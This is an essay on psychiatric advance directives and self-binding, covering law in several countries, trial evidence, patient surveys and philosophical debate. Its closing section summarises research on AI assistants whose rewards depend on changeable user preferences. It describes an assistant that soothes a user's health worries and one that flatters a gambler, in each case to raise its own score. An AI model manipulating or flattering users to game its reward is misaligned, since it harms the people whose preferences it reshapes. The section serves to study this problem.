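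Some emergencies leave only minutes to act, as when a user writes that they have taken an overdose. The assistant can urge them to call an ambulance immediately, or offer to call one if it can place calls. This needs no procedure because it doesn't override their preferences. Software can also give notice very quickly before it acts. Some phones, for example, sound an alarm and count down before calling for help after a severe car crash, so that an unhurt driver can cancel. This design suits a suicidal user less well, because they may cancel the call in order to die.

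A reviewer on duty around the clock could read the last few messages in a couple of minutes. If none is available, there is a reasonable case for letting the assistant call an ambulance and having a person review the call the next day. Mental health law likewise lets doctors act first in an emergency and complete the formalities afterwards. The exception should apply only to explicit statements, such as someone saying they have taken an overdose, and never to a guess about their mood. It should permit only the call, and not other measures such as freezing the person's bank card for a month.

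## Psychiatric advance directives in law and practice

Most people with an episodic illness are well between crises and can say then how they want to be treated in the next one. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. P hates compulsory care, but when he is well he asks for it to start sooner next time, "even if I seem to still have some control". Whether anyone may act on that request depends on where he lives and what kind of directive he writes.

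### Four kinds of directive

| Kind | Who signs | What it can demand | Whether the person can revoke it in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of wishes | The person | Only that clinicians consider it | Yes |
| Advance refusal | The person, sometimes with a witness | That doctors withhold a named treatment | In England, only with capacity; in Germany, without formalities |
| Joint crisis plan | The person and the treatment team | Usually nothing enforceable, though both sides have agreed to it | Yes |
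| Self-binding directive | The person and the treatment team | Admission or treatment despite a later refusal | No, not in the crisis it covers |

*Main kinds of psychiatric advance directive. Details vary by country.*

*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these documents by signature and revocation. In practice, one document may combine several kinds. P could ask for a particular hospital, refuse a drug that once made him ill and consent in advance to detention, and each clause would have different legal force. Many legal systems also let a person appoint someone to decide for them.

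The rules on revocation differ for good reason. A patient who withdraws an advance refusal is agreeing to care, so making that easy carries little risk. But a self-binding directive would be useless if P could cancel it as soon as he became manic.

### The Dutch procedure

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with a law on self-binding directives. The rules date from 2008, and the current version has been in force since 2020 as part of the Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) sets out the law's main safeguards, and *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the court procedure.

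1. **Drafting.** A person aged 16 or over, with capacity to decide about their psychiatric care, writes the directive with the clinician in charge of that care. A relative or a patient advocate can help.
2. **Capacity.** An independent doctor, or another kind of expert approved by the minister, certifies whether the person has capacity.
3. **Trigger.** The directive describes the circumstances in which clinicians must give compulsory care to prevent serious harm.
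4. **Limits.** It also names the care, the longest it may last, the conditions for ending it and the relatives to contact.
5. **Signing.** The person, the clinician and the institution's medical director all sign and date it.
6. **Authorization.** When the trigger seems to have occurred, a psychiatrist who hasn't treated the person for at least a year examines them. A public prosecutor then petitions a civil judge, who decides.
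7. **Expiry.** The directive lapses at the end of the period it sets. To change or withdraw it sooner, the person must go through the same steps as for writing it.

The directive is binding mainly because of the rule on withdrawal. A man in a manic episode can't withdraw his directive unless an independent doctor first certifies that he has capacity. The same rule also inconveniences someone who has changed their mind while well.

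The trigger is harder to get right. Gergel and Owen cite a directive under the earlier Dutch rules that authorized six weeks of detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed two of eight signs. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, so she might have met the condition by preparing for Christmas. They object that the Dutch model seemed to rely on the signs alone, regardless of whether the patient had lost capacity. Under the 2020 law's general rule, clinicians must respect a patient's wishes about compulsory care unless the patient lacks capacity, or there is a danger to life or a serious risk to others. That gives capacity a larger role, although the chapter on self-binding directives requires a capacity assessment only when the person writes the directive.

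The procedure is also slow. Authorization can take more than four weeks, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023). Patients with mania often regain capacity in about a month, so a judge could authorize treatment for an episode that is nearly over. In an urgent case the mayor can authorize temporary care at once, but people write these directives to get help before their situation becomes that urgent.

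*Choosing to limit choice* (2012) had already warned that too many detailed rules could defeat the purpose of giving patients more say. The government now accepts much of this criticism of the wider law. *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, its explanatory memorandum to a draft amendment, reports that clinicians find the procedures too long and complex, and that paperwork takes time away from patients. Under the draft, a clinician could start care based on a directive once the prosecutor has filed the petition, without waiting for the judge's ruling.

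But the draft requires the ordinary grounds for compulsory care as well as the circumstances in the directive. One of those grounds is serious harm, which the memorandum explains as a substantial risk that people will harm themselves or others. So the directive would speed up care without clearly lowering the threshold for it, although P wants a lower threshold.

### England and New Jersey

England and Wales have no law on self-binding directives, but the Mental Health Act 2025 will require health bodies to make arrangements to tell people about advance choice documents and help people write them. People with capacity can use these documents to record which treatments they would want or refuse if they were later detained, and whom they would want doctors to consult. Like most of the Act, these duties had not taken effect by mid-2026.

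An advance choice document won't let patients insist on a treatment. A valid advance refusal of medication will have the same limited protection as a refusal that a detained patient with capacity makes at the time. An advance refusal of electroconvulsive therapy already binds doctors except in an emergency.

P could still use English law for something close to self-binding. Scholten and colleagues describe a proposed model in which he asks in advance to be assessed under the Mental Health Act if particular symptoms appear and he has probably lost capacity. The usual assessors would still have to agree that he needed admission, but they could use his document as evidence.

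New Jersey has a law specifically on psychiatric directives. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* (Appel, 2024) explains that a directive there is binding unless following it would violate the accepted standard of mental health care, a court order or a statute, or would endanger the life or health of the patient or someone else. These exceptions are so wide that a directive is strongest where doctors have little reason to disagree with it. In New Jersey, as in England, acutely psychotic patients could probably use a directive to choose between suitable antipsychotics but not to refuse them all.

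American courts have also been wary of letting people bind themselves to treatment. An 1857 New York law let people with alcohol problems commit themselves to an asylum for a year, but when Walter Baker wanted to leave early, a court ordered his release. A federal court in Kentucky later held that Emery Lloyd, who had agreed to stay in treatment for drug use, had a constitutional right to leave. Those arrangements were meant to hold whether or not the patient had lost capacity, so the cases are weaker authority against a directive that applies only once the patient has lost capacity.

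### Hargrave v. Vermont

In 1999 Nancy Hargrave, a Vermont woman diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia, signed a durable power of attorney for health care, which appoints someone to make medical decisions if the signer can't. She used it to refuse "any and all anti-psychotic, neuroleptic, psychotropic or psychoactive medications". Appel notes that no available evidence suggested she lacked capacity when she signed.

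A Vermont statute allowed a court to override an advance directive if the patient had been committed for mental illness and hadn't improved significantly after 45 days without the drugs they had refused. Patients with physical illnesses faced no similar rule. Hargrave argued that this violated the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids public bodies to discriminate against disabled people. Vermont replied that committed patients were dangerous. A federal district court ruled for Hargrave, and in 2003 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed, pointing out that the state commits some patients only because they are a danger to themselves, and that a past commitment doesn't prove a present danger to others.

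The ruling requires equal treatment but doesn't create a free-standing right to refuse medication. As Paul Appelbaum put it, once a state gives legal force to medical directives, it can't exclude committed psychiatric patients. In principle, a state could comply by weakening everyone's directives.

The decision binds only Vermont, New York and Connecticut, and Appel finds that it has changed little in practice. No similar rulings followed elsewhere. Appelbaum had feared that the ruling would put clinicians off directives altogether, because they might have to house patients they couldn't treat. Hargrave's directive still let the state keep her in hospital, and Appel thinks she had in effect chosen a long stay over medication. That choice may be reasonable, but long stays are expensive for the hospital.

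Germany applies the same principle nationwide. Gloeckler and colleagues report that a valid advance refusal of treatment binds German doctors even when the patient is involuntarily committed and treatment would be in the patient's interests. German hospitals, like those in New York after Rivers v. Katz, can therefore have dangerous patients whom they may hold but not treat, and there is still little guidance on what to do.

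Patients rarely seem to use directives to refuse all care, although doctors often worry that binding directives would lead them to do so. Appel cites a review of 42 studies in which 0.3 percent of participants used a directive to refuse hospital admission under any circumstances. Most participants wanted to influence their care, for example by avoiding group therapy.

### Effects on compulsory admission

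Two meta-analyses suggest that planning ahead reduces compulsory admissions. Molyneux and colleagues found a reduction of 25 percent, and de Jong and colleagues found 23 percent. If 40 of every 100 patients would otherwise have a compulsory admission, a reduction of that size would spare about ten of them. Each analysis pooled only a few trials, and some trials appeared in both, so the two results are not independent.

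The individual trials are less consistent. In an English trial of joint crisis plans with 160 patients, published in 2004, 13 percent of those with a plan later received compulsory care, compared with 27 percent of those without one. In 2013, a much larger English trial with 569 patients found almost no difference, with rates of 18 percent with a plan and 20 percent without one. The researchers thought some clinics had not done the planning properly and had folded it into routine meetings that paid little attention to what patients wanted.

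A French trial published in 2022 is more encouraging. It enrolled 394 people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder. Half were offered help with writing a directive by peer workers, who had experienced mental illness themselves. Within a year, 27 percent of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 percent of the others. That is about one fewer person admitted for every eight offered help.

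Appel regards a study by the sociologist Jeffrey Swanson and his colleagues as the strongest American evidence. The study compared 147 people who had completed a directive with 92 who hadn't over two years. Completing one was associated with about half the odds of coercive events such as police transport, restraint and forced medication. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide, since people who finish a long form may be more organized, less ill or on better terms with their clinicians.

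None of these studies tested self-binding. They mostly concern plans that help patients and clinicians agree, so they can't show what happens when a directive lets clinicians use force earlier. The number of compulsory admissions may also be the wrong measure for someone like P, because if his directive worked, he would be admitted against his will sooner, and perhaps for a shorter time.

### The survey of people with bipolar disorder

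In 2017, a British survey asked people with bipolar disorder, reached through the charity Bipolar UK, what they thought of self-binding. Gergel, Das and colleagues analyzed replies from 932 of them in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021). Of these, 719 (77 percent) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 (13 percent) were undecided and 90 (10 percent) were against it.

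The researchers then studied 565 written explanations. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89 percent said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that they want to die when depressed but not when well. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, and only eight people presented self-binding as a way to reduce the risk of suicide. Some described it as a form of control. "It gives back the power to me," wrote a person who had given staff permission to detain them if necessary.

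About half of the 65 opponents raised practical problems, such as outdated plans. Four in ten said their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and the same share said self-binding would violate their rights or autonomy. One person enjoyed mania, found it productive and expected a psychiatrist would never accept this. A few opposed directives because they trusted doctors more than their own earlier predictions. One of them preferred treatment for current symptoms to "some guess made the previous year".

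The survey has serious weaknesses in both its sample and its wording. The response rate was under 6 percent, and people on a charity's mailing list may be unusually willing to see themselves as ill. The question was also mildly worded. Respondents were told that some people think self-binding is a good idea, then asked whether an advance care plan should be respected even if its author no longer agrees with it. The question didn't mention hospitals, locked doors or injections.

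Still, many respondents knew from experience what compulsory care involves. About a third of those who gave reasons had been detained at least once, and detention was somewhat more common among supporters (36 percent) than opponents (25 percent). The results are good evidence that a substantial number of people with bipolar disorder want self-binding, though they don't show that three-quarters do. That makes it difficult to defend a ban on self-binding as done on patients' behalf.

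### What happens to directives in practice

Interviews can show why a directive succeeds or fails. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues spoke to seven Dutch patients with self-binding directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023). Potthoff and colleagues heard from 22 people in Germany, where no law specifically covers self-binding, so their participants were mostly imagining how it would work. Earlier, researchers in Britain discussed a draft form with ten patients, three relatives and nineteen professionals.

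People in all three countries hoped for similar benefits, including earlier help, shorter stays and less damage to money, work and relationships. They also expected that relatives would no longer have to guess what the person wanted. German patients particularly wanted to avoid feeling shame and guilt after a manic episode. One Dutch patient had used a directive to rule out a hospital where they knew too many people, a preference that probably mattered more to the patient than it would to a judge.

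Several participants thought a directive could prevent compulsory care as well as authorize it, because clinicians could show patients their own words and persuade them to come in voluntarily. Others thought force would feel different if they had asked for it. "I wanted to be tied up, so to speak," one German patient said, imagining looking back on it.

Scholten and colleagues compared the three countries and concluded that people voiced few or no worries about an increase in coercion. That conclusion is a little too reassuring. Potthoff and colleagues, whose study is part of the comparison, list an increase in coercion through misuse among the five main risks their participants saw. Those participants also feared that relatives or professionals would pressure the person writing the directive, and that a psychiatrist might wrongly find a lack of capacity. The Dutch sample may also be skewed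 toward people with good experiences of directives. Van Melle and colleagues found their patients through professionals who worked with directives, and patients whose directives had led to a bad admission may have been harder to reach that way.

Dutch law has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, but very few people in the Netherlands have written one, and clinicians rarely give compulsory care based on one. Many professionals don't know the rules or have no time to help. Practical help seems to matter a great deal. In an American trial published by Swanson and colleagues in 2006, about 61 percent of patients offered a guided session completed an ordinary psychiatric directive, compared with 3 percent of those given only information.

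Even a completed directive may be missing when needed. A crisis can involve the police, a family doctor and an unfamiliar hospital, and perhaps none of them has a copy. If they find it, they may disagree about what it means, or the hospital it names may have no free bed. In 2021 the UK had 0.34 psychiatric beds per 1,000 people, compared with 0.79 in the Netherlands and 1.30 in Germany.

Patients may trust their clinicians less after having a directive ignored than if they had never written one. Appel cites a review of 30 studies in which patients were already nervous about telling a doctor that they had a directive, because they thought it might provoke a hostile response or even compulsory treatment.

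### A person's own signs as evidence of capacity

Most directives take effect only after someone has found that the patient lacks capacity. Gergel and Owen propose using the directive earlier, as evidence in the capacity assessment. P's list of warning signs includes fast speech, irritability, grandiose ideas, "bible-bashing", traveling and talking about philosophical questions. A request for flights to Iceland in search of universal truths would therefore be much stronger evidence of illness in P than in a stranger.

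Under their proposal, P would write the directive with a clinician who knows his history, while he has capacity and nobody is pressuring him. He could specify how many signs must appear before it applies. Once they appeared, his team would offer him the agreed treatment. If he refused, they would assess his capacity immediately, and the assessors would have to take his list into account. They could admit and treat him as the directive recommends only if they found that he lacked capacity, with the usual tribunal oversight. P could also describe the signs that he had recovered, and he could revoke the directive whenever he had capacity.

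A directive in which P describes his own signs of illness should help when he gives fluent answers while becoming manic. An assessor who has never met P may see a lively man who likes philosophy. The directive lets the assessor ask why he is now doing the things he said would mean he was ill.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a personal list could add. Suppose P shows two of his signs in 80 percent of the weeks when an episode is starting, but in only 5 percent of ordinary weeks. If his family's other observations suggest a 10 percent chance that an episode has begun, seeing two signs raises it to 64 percent. That is ample reason to assess him but not enough to detain him, partly because an episode can begin before he loses capacity. Under this proposal a false alarm leads to an unwanted interview, whereas in the older Dutch example it could lead to six weeks of compulsory care.

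Even an interview burdens P if it happens whenever he opens a Bible. The list could also bias the assessors, who may treat each sign as proof and stop listening to his reasons. Gergel and Owen acknowledge that the directive would make the threshold for finding incapacity depend more on the patient's own account of the illness. That seems acceptable as long as the assessors still have to explain what P can't understand, appreciate or weigh at the time of the assessment. Otherwise the assessment becomes a formality, and the outcome again depends on the signs alone.

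The timing raises a deeper difficulty. Gergel and Owen write that mania usually begins gradually and that it can be hard to tell when a patient loses capacity, although many survey respondents described a clear switch from healthy to distorted thinking. P asked for admission even if he *seemed* to have some control. If he has lost capacity despite seeming in control, his directive can help an assessor recognize that. If he still has capacity, the proposal lets him refuse treatment and revoke the directive. His team would then have to wait for him to get worse, which is what he wrote the directive to prevent.

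## Whether the earlier or the later wish should prevail

P asks for early admission when he is well, but refuses it as he becomes manic. A statute can specify which of these wishes his doctors should follow, but it doesn't explain why that wish should prevail.

### The case for self-binding

The usual defense of a self-binding directive rests on four premises.

1. P had capacity when he wrote the directive.
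2. His present refusal comes from his illness, which has taken away his capacity to decide about treatment.
3. The man who refuses is the same person as the man who wrote the directive.
4. When a person's capable choice conflicts with one they make without capacity, the capable choice takes precedence.

If all four are true, his doctors should follow the directive.

Someone could accept the first premise and still doubt that P's choice was well informed. One reason Dresser gives for limiting dementia directives, in the slides *Advance Care Planning*, is that people are poor at predicting what their lives with dementia will be like. A healthy person who writes such a directive has never had dementia, whereas P has had about twenty admissions and knows what he is describing. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, would let people bind themselves only after earlier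 relapses, and only to treatments that had already worked for them. P could still misjudge if he wrote the directive while ashamed in the weeks after an episode, so it would be sensible to ask him again a few months later.

The second premise claims both that the illness caused the refusal and that it removed the person's capacity, but an illness can cause a refusal without removing capacity. A manic man might also refuse a particular hospital because a nurse there once hurt him, a reason he would still give when well. Doctors therefore have to check whether the premise holds for each refusal. Gergel and colleagues describe the main concern about self-binding as being certain that the person's capacity is impaired when the directive takes effect.

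### Whether it is the same person

The philosopher Derek Parfit's theory of identity gives some reason to question the third premise, obvious as it looks. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that a person's survival over time involves only physical and psychological connections, and that the psychological ones can weaken by degrees.

Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, and tells her to regard a husband without these ideals as a "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she could plausibly refuse, on the ground that the man who received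 her promise no longer exists to release her from it.

The story supports self-binding less than it appears to. If the manic P is a different person from the well P, then doctors who follow the well P's wishes detain and inject someone who never agreed to it, whereas the Russian's wife only withholds her consent. Parfit also notes that people can promise to help a friend and all of the friend's later selves, but that it is much less clear whether they can bind their own later selves.

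Parfit explains more ordinary cases without successive selves. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to hand over cigarettes, the smoker can't cancel the promise by begging for one, because addiction clouds judgment. He says the same of Odysseus tied to the mast. But most people believe that someone whose judgment is unclouded can always waive a promise made to them. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. P's directive resembles the smoker's request, which assumes that the smoker who begs for a cigarette is the same person who asked for the promise.

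The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser used the psychological theory of identity to challenge advance directives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, she argued in 1986 that dementia can change someone so drastically that the patient is no longer the person who signed the directive, in which case it expresses someone else's wishes. She also argued that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so serving interests the patient no longer has achieves nothing.

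Buchanan and Brock replied that whether the earlier wish should prevail depends on whether the later individual is still a person in the full moral sense. If not, they thought, the earlier person keeps something like a property right over the later individual, much as people have a say over their own corpses. That claim is hard to accept about a woman who enjoys her garden, and it doesn't apply to P, who is plainly a person when he is manic.

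The identity objection is much weaker for an illness from which people recover. When a manic episode ends, P has the memories, character and debts of the man who wrote the directive. If mania had replaced him with somebody else, he would have stopped existing and come back many times. He also has to live with the consequences, such as a flat with no bed, whereas a person with advanced dementia will never recover enough to judge how others treated them.

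### The authority of earlier convictions

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives the best-known argument for the fourth premise in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). He argues that we should respect choices that look bad for the chooser because autonomy lets people shape a whole life according to their own values. He finds it inadequate to say that people usually know their own interests best, because we let people smoke even when they themselves think they shouldn't. On his view, people who have lost the general ability to shape their lives by their values have no right to have their present choices prevail, but their earlier choices about how others should treat them keep their force, which he calls precedent autonomy.

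Dworkin's central example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. After an accident, he begs. If he is of sound mind, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. If the accident has temporarily deranged him, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy, although he is pleading for it. The doctors expect the same regret in both cases, so the refusal is justified by his inability to change his mind while deranged, rather than by the regret.

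Dworkin extends this conclusion to permanent dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993) he discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and struck the medical student who met her as one of the happiest people he had known. If Margo had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment should she develop dementia, then on Dworkin's view her autonomy would require her doctors to let her die. He admitted in 1986 that people might be unable to refuse a plea for life, but insisted that granting the plea would violate the patient's autonomy.

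In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that people with dementia can still form what Dworkin calls critical interests, meaning interests in having what they value come about. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them, and Alzheimer's disease can destroy the ability to act on values while sparing the ability to hold them. A patient who once prized independence above everything may now care most about her family, though she is too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks the patient's present values should govern, and that her caregivers should help her act on them. Seana Shiffrin requires even less and would protect anyone who can exercise a will and control their own experience.

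Jaworska's reply is persuasive for many people with dementia, but it doesn't defeat self-binding for mania, even though people in a manic episode often hold values with great intensity. P's usual values will return when he recovers, whereas the woman with Alzheimer's disease has permanently lost her old commitment to independence and has only her present values to live by. Helping people act on their values can also mean refusing what they ask for. In one of Jaworska's examples, a person with dementia badly wants a new truck but doesn't see that buying it would endanger the grandchildren's financial security. A manic father who adores his children and is giving away their rent money is in much the same position.

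Some philosophers reject precedent autonomy. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respect for autonomy requires honoring only the desires that a person can still be said to have. The article treats temporary incapacity as a separate objection to its view. A sleeping vegetarian is still a vegetarian, and perhaps P still wants to keep his furniture even while he is giving it away, although P, unlike the sleeper, is awake and arguing.

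Dworkin's argument fits episodic illness better than it fits dementia, since the deranged Witness will recover. One of his notes may pose a problem. It describes a patient who is lucid from time to time but wants something different each time. Dworkin denies that this patient has autonomy "periodically", because giving structure to a life takes time. P differs from that patient if he asks for the same thing whenever he is well, and his directive is one way of giving his life a structure that outlasts his episodes.

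A bigger difficulty is that Dworkin is writing about a general loss of the ability to direct one's life, whereas doctors assess capacity for one decision at a time. The fourth premise is therefore easiest to defend if it is narrowed so that the directive outranks only the present choices P lacks the capacity to make.

The UN disability committee, which rejects capacity tests, would oppose even that. Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, point out that if doctors may not ask whether P has capacity, they have no grounds for preferring his earlier instructions to his present refusal, and the directive fails in the crisis he wrote it for. They define autonomy as the ability to shape one's life by one's own conception of the good, rather than the ability to do what one wants at a given moment. Their argument is a strong one against the committee, which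 itself recommends advance planning.

### When the later person still has capacity

Suppose an assessor sees P in the first days of an episode and finds that he can understand the options, weigh them and decide. P says he has changed his mind. The second premise is then false, and Parfit's smoker and Dworkin's deranged Witness are no longer good comparisons. Both philosophers would generally let a person of sound mind withdraw the earlier request.

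Standing and Lawlor think doctors should sometimes hold a patient to an earlier wish. They focus on what they call spiralling, the period between remission and relapse when warning signs appear but many patients still pass a capacity assessment. They describe Lucy, a microbiology professor with schizophrenia, who feels well for so long that she stops her medication. She grows distrustful, begins to hear voices, disappears, and lives on the street until the police bring her to an emergency room. She recovers and goes back to work, and then the cycle, which early treatment might have broken, starts again.

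Their first argument for the earlier wish is that capacity comes in degrees. Lucy may be above the threshold both when she signs the directive and when she later refuses, but further above it when she signs. Doctors could compare the two levels, or set a higher threshold for anyone who has a directive. The premise is surely right, but the purpose of a threshold is to let anyone above it decide for themselves, however far above it they are. Most people reason better in the morning than late at night, but we don't think their morning decisions should bind them at night.

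The second argument appeals to what people find most meaningful, such as their relationships, reputation and principles. Standing and Lawlor would ask which of the two decisions fits these concerns better. If Lucy's work matters most to her, the argument favors treatment. But it also requires a doctor to judge what matters most to a capable patient, who may be telling the doctor that it has changed.

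Standing and Lawlor also argue that holding patients to a directive is only soft paternalism, because it is temporary. A crew of soft paternalists could tell Ulysses that he is free to return to the Sirens once he is out of earshot. Standing and Lawlor add that Ulysses might well pass a capacity assessment while the Sirens sang. He could explain that everyone before him had died on the rocks, and that he was willing to risk death to be the first to reach the Sirens. Anyone who would still keep him tied up accepts overriding some people who pass a capacity assessment.

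The Ulysses example is powerful, but his crew only have to keep sailing. Mill's officer can stop the man at the bridge and ask whether he knows it is unsafe without changing his answer, but weeks of medication may change Lucy's. So a short hold while her own psychiatrist talks to her fits the soft paternalist's reasoning far better than a full course of treatment.

Finally, they deny that leaving Lucy alone is automatically the morally safer choice. They accept that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but describe a father who lets his baby starve because he thinks smothering her would be worse. They argue that his omission is just as bad because the baby depends on him, although the baby, unlike Lucy, isn't refusing help. Doctors also have a duty of care, and Lucy asked for their help because she expected to refuse it later. Standing and Lawlor concede that this argument alone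 produces a stalemate, which their other arguments have to break.

They also suggest how to recognize a real change of mind. Jack, who has a directive, might make an appointment with his psychiatrist to explain that he no longer wants it, or he might insist that he is fine when the police pick him up after he has stopped his medication. Only the first looks like someone who has reconsidered a plan. This is a useful clue, but people often rethink a commitment only when they are about to lose something because of it. If doctors treat Jack's timing as decisive, he loses the right to change his mind at the only moment when it matters to him.

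Together, the four arguments justify responding quickly and asking searching questions about why the person has changed their mind, but not forcing medication on someone who answers those questions well.

### Compulsory care at the patient's own request

Self-binding also depends on the treatment helping, which is doubtful for some patients. Borderline personality disorder involves rapidly changing emotions, repeated crises and often self-harm. In Sweden, patients with the disorder sometimes come to an emergency unit and agree to admission only if it is compulsory, because they fear they will otherwise leave and act on suicidal impulses. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) treats this as a form of self-binding and rejects five arguments for it.

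One argument for following the earlier wish is that brain processes remove the patient's free will in a crisis. Lundahl and her coauthors answer that if brain processes removed free will, they would remove everyone's, so the argument would also justify detaining healthy people. Another argument is that the patient chose the paternalism herself, but the doctor may still have to restrain a capable person who now objects. Doctors also argue that patients lack capacity in a crisis, but the studies that Lundahl and her coauthors cite, some of them small, suggest that most patients keep it.

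The fourth argument is that the earlier request expresses the patient's authentic self. Lundahl and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably tell which of two conflicting desires is more authentic. They suspect that doctors call the self-destructive desire inauthentic because they dislike its consequences. The patient could also become "a prisoner of her previous self" if the earlier wish always prevailed.

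The remaining argument is practical. Detaining a patient overnight may be less safe than it seems to the doctor on duty. British guidelines warn that taking over responsibility can weaken these patients' ability to look after themselves, and Lundahl and colleagues find no evidence that admission protects them from suicide. They also cite research linking the use of crisis services to later suicide risk. That link may partly arise because people in greater danger seek more help, and Lundahl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a single night's detention does the same harm.

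They conclude that compulsory care needs good evidence both that the patient lacks capacity and that the care will help, whatever she agreed to beforehand. They limit this conclusion to borderline personality disorder and allow that mania may be different. But the requirement of benefit ought to apply more widely, because advance consent only makes an effective treatment easier to justify and doesn't change whether the treatment works.

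### What later thanks prove

Doctors who override a refusal often hope that the patient will eventually thank them. Those thanks are good evidence that the override was right only if patients would be less likely to give them after a wrongful one. If a treatment leaves nearly everyone approving of it, whether or not it was right to impose it, a patient's approval is almost no evidence that the doctor was right.

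The case of J.S., which the *Hastings Center Report* discussed in 1982, largely avoids this problem. According to Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014), J.S. agreed in advance to take part in research on an experimental drug and later refused. The research unit's lawyer decided that the earlier consent didn't override the refusal, so J.S. left the program. Once he was back on his usual antipsychotic and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance. Forced treatment can't have produced this request, because he hadn't received any. The antipsychotic may have influenced him, but it brought back a wish he had already expressed.

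J.S.'s plea suggests that his refusal was passing. Dworkin gives later opinion roughly this role, in which it can confirm that someone hadn't really changed their mind while they were able to. Later opinion can't justify the override by itself, because doctors would then be free to impose anything that patients could be brought to like.

A patient's gratitude is also more convincing if they predicted it in a directive than if they first express it on the ward, where they may need the doctor's approval to go home. Researchers have to account for people they can't reach. Suppose a hospital treats 100 people against their will, 70 answer a survey and 50 of those approve. The approval rate is 71 percent among those who replied, but could be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent among everyone treated.

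An opinion can deserve respect even if an intervention helped produce it. *Consent in flux* considers people who receive a brain-computer interface, an implant that connects the brain to a computer. A participant may agree beforehand that doctors can remove the device, then want to keep it. The article argues that nobody should presume she is less autonomous merely because her preferences changed after the implant. If she has capacity, her present wish should usually carry substantial weight. By the same reasoning, a recovered patient's approval is a good reason to offer the same treatment next time, even if it is weak evidence that the first override was right.

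### An assistant that can change what people want

An AI assistant raises the same problem whenever it affects the preferences it is supposed to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. If its developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

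Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that repeatedly observes the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward. In the ordinary version, a fixed rule sets the reward. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action a is then R(a; θ) (omitting the state of the world for simplicity), so the same action can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. The action also affects θ at the next step.

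Last month, the gambler told the assistant to refuse any help with betting, but tonight the gambler wants the odds on a match. Suppose that refusing would restore last month's caution, giving only the odds would leave tonight's preferences unchanged, and flattering the gambler's judgment would make the gambler enthusiastic about betting. The scores in this example are invented.

| What the assistant does | Scored by last month's preferences | Scored by tonight's preferences | Scored by the preferences that result |
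|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | +10 | −5 | +10 |
| Gives the odds | −5 | +10 | +10 |
| Gives the odds and flatters | −20 | +5 | +20 |

*How one gambler would score three replies at different times.*

An assistant that serves the initial preferences refuses, one that serves the current preferences gives the odds, and one that serves the final preferences flatters. The problem gets worse when the assistant plans further ahead. Over two nights, giving the odds each time scores 10 + 10 = 20, while flattering each time scores 5 + 20 = 25, because the enthusiast gives the second night's score. So an assistant that always serves the current preferences will flatter from the first night if it plans for both.

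Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose.

| Objective | Whose preferences score an action | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Rewards any manipulation that ends in approval |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences and make the later person miserable |
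| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, if they change only as they would have anyway | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait, and weakens planning |
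| Privileged | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgment |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

*The eight objectives in Carroll and colleagues' comparison.*

Serving the initial preferences is closest to following a directive, and it can go badly even when the person isn't ill. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant serving Derek's initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, giving no weight to his later unhappiness at every step.

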